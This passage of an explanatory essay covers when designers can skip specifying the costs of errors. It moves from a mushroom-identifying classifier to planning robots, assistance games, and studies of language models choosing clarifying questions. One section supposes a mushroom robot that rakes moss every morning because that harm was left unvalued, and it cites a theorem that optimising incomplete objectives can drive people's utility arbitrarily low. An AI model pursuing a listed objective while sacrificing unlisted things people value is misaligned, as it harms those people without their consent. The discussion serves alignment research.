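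The argument is weaker for very small probabilities. The same weight turns a death-cap risk of 0.001 into 0.09 and a risk of 0.02 into 0.67, so training with it would push a network to distinguish the two risks. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities and might help where learning is easy. But the weights also made the results worse in the pneumonia task, where only 0.3 percent of the training X-rays showed the disease.

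The experiments used one weight for each true class, not a separate cost for each kind of error, and did not test networks on changed data. The model of incentives treats a network as if it first formed probabilities and then chose what to report, which a real network need not do. Autor and colleagues released the study as a working paper, before peer review. Even so, their result supports Elkan's older advice to leave costs out of training. Designers who follow that advice need to check calibration more carefully, because adjusting for costs afterwards relies on accurate probabilities.

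### When a skipped cost matters again

A cost that the designers could safely leave unspecified at launch may matter a year later. Suppose the app is released in a region where the ratio of death caps to field mushrooms is 20 times that in the training data. If the mushrooms still look the same, the odds that a given photograph shows a death cap are 20 times as high, so a reported risk of 0.001 should now be 0.0196. For that photograph, asking whether c is 1 or 100 was worth nothing in the old region but is worth about 0.48 in the new one. Designers who know how common each species is can make this correction without retraining the network.

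New users may also have different costs. If the designers skipped a question because c could not exceed 100, they need to return to it when a hospital starts using the app to identify what a patient has eaten.

Adding a class can reveal risks that the old probabilities could not represent. The yellow stainer, for example, is a poisonous mushroom that resembles the field mushroom. If an app has no class for it, a photograph of one will have its probability divided among the wrong species, and "field mushroom" may well get most of it. Once the designers add the class, some photographs whose classification looked certain will have a plausible poisonous alternative, and the designers will need to ask about the cost of mistaking a yellow stainer for a field mushroom.

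Retraining can change the list even if the classes and users stay the same. For example, switching from the Vision Transformer to ConvNeXt would replace an overconfident network with an underconfident one, so many more pairs would appear confusable until the designers recalibrated the new network.

Designers can prepare for these changes by recording why they skipped each cost. For c, the record might give a highest plausible value of 100 and a lowest switching value of 999. After each change to the model, the classes or the users, a program can recalculate the switching values on a recent sample of photographs and flag any cost whose switching value has moved into the plausible range. Designers need to do nothing until a cost is flagged, but the program relies on the classifier's reported probabilities, so it will miss a pair of classes on which the classifier is confidently wrong.

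To catch these misjudgments, an expert has to identify some of the mushrooms. Suppose the expert checks 200 random photographs that the classifier gives a 0.001 chance of showing a death cap. If that estimate is accurate, the chance of finding two or more death caps is about 2 percent. If the true risk is 0.02, the chance is 91 percent. Finding two should therefore be enough reason to re-examine the estimate. The designers should draw a separate sample for each region or group of users, because a region that supplies 2 percent of the photographs would contribute only about four to a random 200. Checking 1,000 species this way could take up to 200,000 identifications for each group, far more work than answering the cost questions, so it makes sense to start with the deadly species.

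Reports from users cost less but are harder to interpret. Among 10,000 photographs that the app gives a risk of 0.001, the designers should expect 10 death caps, so a single report doesn't suggest that the probabilities are wrong. If 40 users report death caps, the true risk is probably at least four times as high as the app's estimate. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because someone who throws away a misidentified mushroom may never learn what it was.

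Some errors are so rare and harmful that no practical sample would find them in time. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the gorilla incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that with billions of users, even a fault that affects one person in a billion will come to light. Designers should withdraw the label at the first credible report of such an error, and review the error's cost and probability before restoring it.

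## Does the saving carry over from systems that label to systems that act?

A photo app can only mislabel the pictures people give it. Russell's wider programme also covers machines that act, such as robots and personal assistants. Most preferences never affect what these machines should do either, so the machines can skip most questions about the outcomes on their list. But their actions can bring about outcomes that nobody listed, and screening the list will not find those.

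### What replaces the cost matrix

AI researchers have mostly built machines that pursue a fixed objective supplied by people. Russell considers this a mistake because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. In his alternative, the machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their choices, requests and commands as it runs.

Assistance games are the mathematical version of this idea. In the simplest case, a person and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward function, which gives a number for how good each outcome is. Only the person knows this function. The robot starts with a probability for each function the person might have, updates these probabilities by watching the person or asking questions, and tries to maximise the reward.

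In a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions over time, the reward function takes the place of the cost matrix. It assigns a reward r(s,a) to taking action a in state s, so n states and k actions give n × k rewards. The number of states grows even faster than the number of kinds of error a classifier can make. A robot that keeps track of 10 yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible states, and one that keeps track of 20 has more than a million.

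### Only differences between plans matter

Each plan leads to some states more often than others. Let f(s,a) be the number of times a plan is expected to take action a in state s. The value of the plan is then

value of plan f = Σ f(s,a) · r(s,a)

Suppose f is the best plan and g is a rival. If the designers change one reward by D, the gap between the two plans changes by D times the difference in how often they collect that reward. The rival overtakes only if

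|D| × |f(s,a) − g(s,a)| > margin

and the change is in the right direction. This is the margin condition for a classifier, with a difference in frequency in place of the posterior probability. Rewards that both plans collect equally often cancel out, however large they are.

Suppose a robot gathers mushrooms for a restaurant and can spend the morning in a meadow or in a wood. The values below are invented.

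| Outcome | Current value | Times in the meadow plan | Times in the wood plan | The best plan changes if the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a farmer's bridge | −1 | 2 | 2 | never |
| Basket of field mushrooms | 10 | 3 | 1 | falls below 8 |
| Basket of chanterelles | 15 | 0 | 1 | rises above 19 |
| Disturbing a nesting bird | −5 | 0.2 | 0 | falls below −25 |

The meadow plan is worth 27 and the wood plan 23. The owner may have no idea how much the farmer minds the robot crossing the farmer's bridge, but the robot doesn't need to ask, because it crosses twice under either plan. It would need to ask if staying at home were a serious option.

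*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) describes a questioning method built on this principle. The program starts with a lower and an upper limit for every reward and finds the plan with the smallest maximum regret. It also finds the best plan under the rewards least favourable to the first one. For each reward, it multiplies the width of the range by how often either plan collects that reward, then picks the reward with the highest result. The next question is whether that reward is above the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range.

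They first tested the method on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and therefore 50 rewards. On average, the program found a provably optimal plan in fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions and a nearly optimal one in fewer than 50. It asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few. By the end, the ranges still had 67.8 percent of their original total width. When the program instead always asked about the widest range, it reduced this to 15.6 percent but was slower to find good plans, because it learned less about the rewards that mattered.

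The saving was larger in a more realistic problem, where a program had to divide computing resources between two servers as demand changed. With 90 states and 10 actions, the problem had 900 rewards. After about 200 questions, the regret was almost zero, and the questions had covered only 12 percent of the rewards.

Regan and Boutilier attribute the lower number of questions per reward to the problem's structure. Each reward was the sum of what the two servers gained from their resources, minus the cost of moving resources between them. With four possible allocations and three levels of demand per server, there were only 24 such gains to learn. Adding a third server would increase the number of rewards from 900 to 10,800 but the number of gains only to 36. Sharing values across outcomes therefore helps designers of planners as much as sharing costs across groups helps designers of classifiers.

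These experiments used simulated answers that were always correct. Real people may find rewards harder to judge than the costs of errors, because they tend to mix up how good a state is in itself with how good it is for what comes next. For example, the restaurant owner might say that reaching the meadow is worth 30 because of the mushrooms there. If the robot then adds 10 for each basket, it counts the mushrooms twice. The program also had the exact probability of every consequence of its actions. A planner with inaccurate probabilities can skip questions it should ask, as a badly calibrated classifier can.

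### Outcomes that the planner chooses

A classifier's designers can find the costs that matter by testing a representative sample of photographs, because users take the same pictures whatever cost the designers assign to poisonings. A planner's rewards, however, affect which situations it faces, because it uses those rewards to decide where to go. A sample of its past mornings therefore shows only the outcomes that it had reason to bring about under its old rewards.

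Suppose the mushroom robot learns that it can get a fourth basket from the meadow by raking up the moss. Nobody has given raking a value, so the robot treats it as zero. The new plan appears to be worth 37, compared with 27 for the old one, so the robot rakes every morning. If raking ruins the ground at a true cost of 50, each morning is actually worth −13.

Leaving out a cost does less damage in a classifier if the true class is improbable, and the omission doesn't make that class any more likely. But for the robot, leaving out the cost causes an outcome that otherwise never happens to happen every day.

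This is not a problem for Regan and Boutilier's method as long as raking is on the list. Suppose the owner has said only that raking a patch costs between 0 and 100. The method compares every plan the robot could follow, including untried ones, so it would find the raking plan. Raking is worthwhile only if it costs less than 10, the value of the extra basket. The robot can therefore settle the matter by asking whether ruining a patch of moss is worse than coming home with one basket fewer. Because planners choose their outcomes, designers need to screen every outcome the planner could reach, not only those it has met so far.

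### Outcomes missing from the list

A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999,000 possible errors, and a program can list them all, but no such list exists of the errors a robot could make in a wood. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who draft contracts, since both must translate their goals into terms that someone or something else can carry out. Contracts routinely leave things out, partly because it costs too much to think of every contingency and write it down.

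Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such omissions are disastrous. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together. The machine keeps changing the world to increase an objective that includes only J of these attributes, where J is less than L.

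Their main theorem has two conditions. First, for any level of utility u, the feasible states that people rate at u or better must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. If both hold, the machine eventually brings people's utility down to u or below. Because u can be any number, the loss has no limit if the attribute can fall without limit. The theorem applies to every continuous objective that rewards more of each listed attribute, so choosing better weights for those attributes does not help. If the first condition fails, at least one incomplete objective avoids this result.

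The proof starts from the state that scores highest on the machine's objective among those that people rate at u or better. From there, the machine can always raise its score by reducing an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase a listed one. People must therefore rate the highest-scoring states below u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8, for a total utility of 17.6. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5,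 so early results would have suggested that the objective was a good one. Utility then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

The theorem still allows a planner to ask only about preferences that separate the leading plans. The planner skips a question when no plausible value of the reward would change the plan, but it still has an estimate of that reward. It has no estimate for an omitted attribute, so it is free to sacrifice that attribute for any gain. In the model, though, a skipped question can become relevant later. All the attributes compete for the same resources, so one that makes no difference today can become decisive once the machine has used up enough of it.

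Two further results in the paper concern how many attributes an objective needs at any one time. In the first, if people can update the objective often and the machine never wastes resources, they can list only the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource, and replace the list as the world changes. Each small step is then an improvement. In the second, if the machine can also hold every unlisted attribute constant, two attributes at a time are enough to reach the best possible state, provided that people always list the one that brings the most utility per unit of resource and the one that brings the least. People still have to watch all L attributes to know which two to list.

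Holding unlisted attributes constant is close to what Russell expects of a machine that is uncertain about its objective. He says it will generally be "minimally invasive", meaning that it avoids changing things whose value is unknown. The mushroom robot would leave the moss alone until somebody told it otherwise, which is a planner's version of abstention. Before raking, it could also compare the meadow's predicted state with its current one and ask about any difference that hasn't been assigned a value.

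This works only for changes that the robot can represent and predict. If it has no concept of moss, it cannot be uncertain about what moss is worth. Every plan also changes something, even if only the grass the robot flattens as it walks, so the robot still needs some idea of which changes people might care about.

### Learning one of 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in small settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, raised the number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰, using a building game based on Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, and the assistant helps by placing and breaking blocks. The grid has 1,100 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air.

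The assistant uses a neural network to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search algorithm then uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions and choose a promising one. The algorithm extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Predicting each position separately requires only 1,100 predictions, so the assistant does not consider the possible houses one by one, much as group costs replace millions of separate entries in a cost matrix.

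Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with one trained by PPO, a widely used method that learns to act from rewards without separately predicting the goal. They tested both with a simulated person on houses not used in training. The new assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. The best version of the PPO assistant built 7 percent and reduced them to 191. In a separate study, 16 participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for a real expert.

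The result shows that a machine can learn the right objective from an enormous number of possible ones, as long as the objective splits into parts. It offers little guidance on which questions to ask, because the assistant can't ask any and instead learns by watching and from corrections. For example, when a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant broke others like them.

The assistant also knew from the start how bad every mistake was. Each correct action earned one point and each incorrect one lost a point, whichever block it involved, so the loss was in effect uniform. The assistant had to learn which house the person wanted, but not whether a missing wall was worse than a missing flowerpot. Mistakes were also easy to fix, since either player could break a wrong block, whereas an assistant that learned about poisonings from corrections would learn too late.

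### Language models that decide what to ask

Assistants based on language models can ask questions in plain words, and several papers from 2026 test how well they choose which questions to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their value-of-information method on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with hidden preferences like non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. Given examples of other users' preferences, their assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. An assistant trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked satisfied about six percentage points fewer than theirs, so its lower score was not due to asking too few questions.

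The users in this test were simulated, and the assistant looked only one question ahead. In the same paper's tests on ambiguous questions, language-model agents that did not calculate the value of a question generally asked fewer questions when the researchers let them reason longer. More computation does not seem to make a model better at identifying what it needs to ask.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested more directly whether language models ask about the things that matter. They wrote 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and left some facts out of the request and the records. A simulated operator knew these facts and revealed them if the model asked. For each fact, an optimisation program calculated the regret of not knowing it. Most of the facts that mattered had a "twin" that sounded just as important but left the best plan unchanged.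 In one task, an early return deadline for one vehicle changed the best routes, while a similar deadline for another vehicle did not.

Some facts had a large effect on the outcome but were not worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend was the same at either price, so the regret was zero. The price of maltose did change the best blend. Other facts mattered only in combination. A 25-minute limit on rides made no difference by itself, but it changed the best plan once the model had the other hidden facts.

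The models were poor at telling the two kinds of fact apart. The three that regularly asked questions discovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins. This small difference disappeared on the 17 larger tasks for which the optimisation program could prove which plan was best. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models tested, asked an average of 11.2 questions on these tasks but discovered only 37 percent of the facts that mattered. Across all tasks, 58 percent of its first plans were impossible to carry out, but it planned almost perfectly when it received every fact in advance.

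Only 9 percent of the hidden facts changed the objective, so the tasks mostly tested questions about circumstances rather than preferences. Preferences may be easier or harder to ask about. About two-thirds of the facts either changed a number in the model or made something unavailable, such as a truck or a road. A planner could screen for many of these by checking which entries in its records would change the plan if they were wrong. Another quarter added a constraint, which screening could miss because the records may contain no entry for a rule that nobody wrote down.

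Some models of questioning avoid this difficulty by assuming a complete list of things to ask about. In *When to Ask a Question* (2026), an assistant starts with a list of which preferences a user has, asks about some of them, and guesses the rest. An assistant without such a list could ask an open question, such as whether there is anything else it should know. Tang and colleagues told their operators not to answer such questions, because one reply could have revealed every hidden fact.

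Outside a test, an open question may be the best way to learn about a missing outcome, but the people asked will not always think of that outcome. In 79 sessions, 19 people played the operator with the hidden facts in front of them. When the model proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. An uncalibrated simulated operator left it out only 7 percent of the time, so tests with simulated users can make learning from people look easier than it is.
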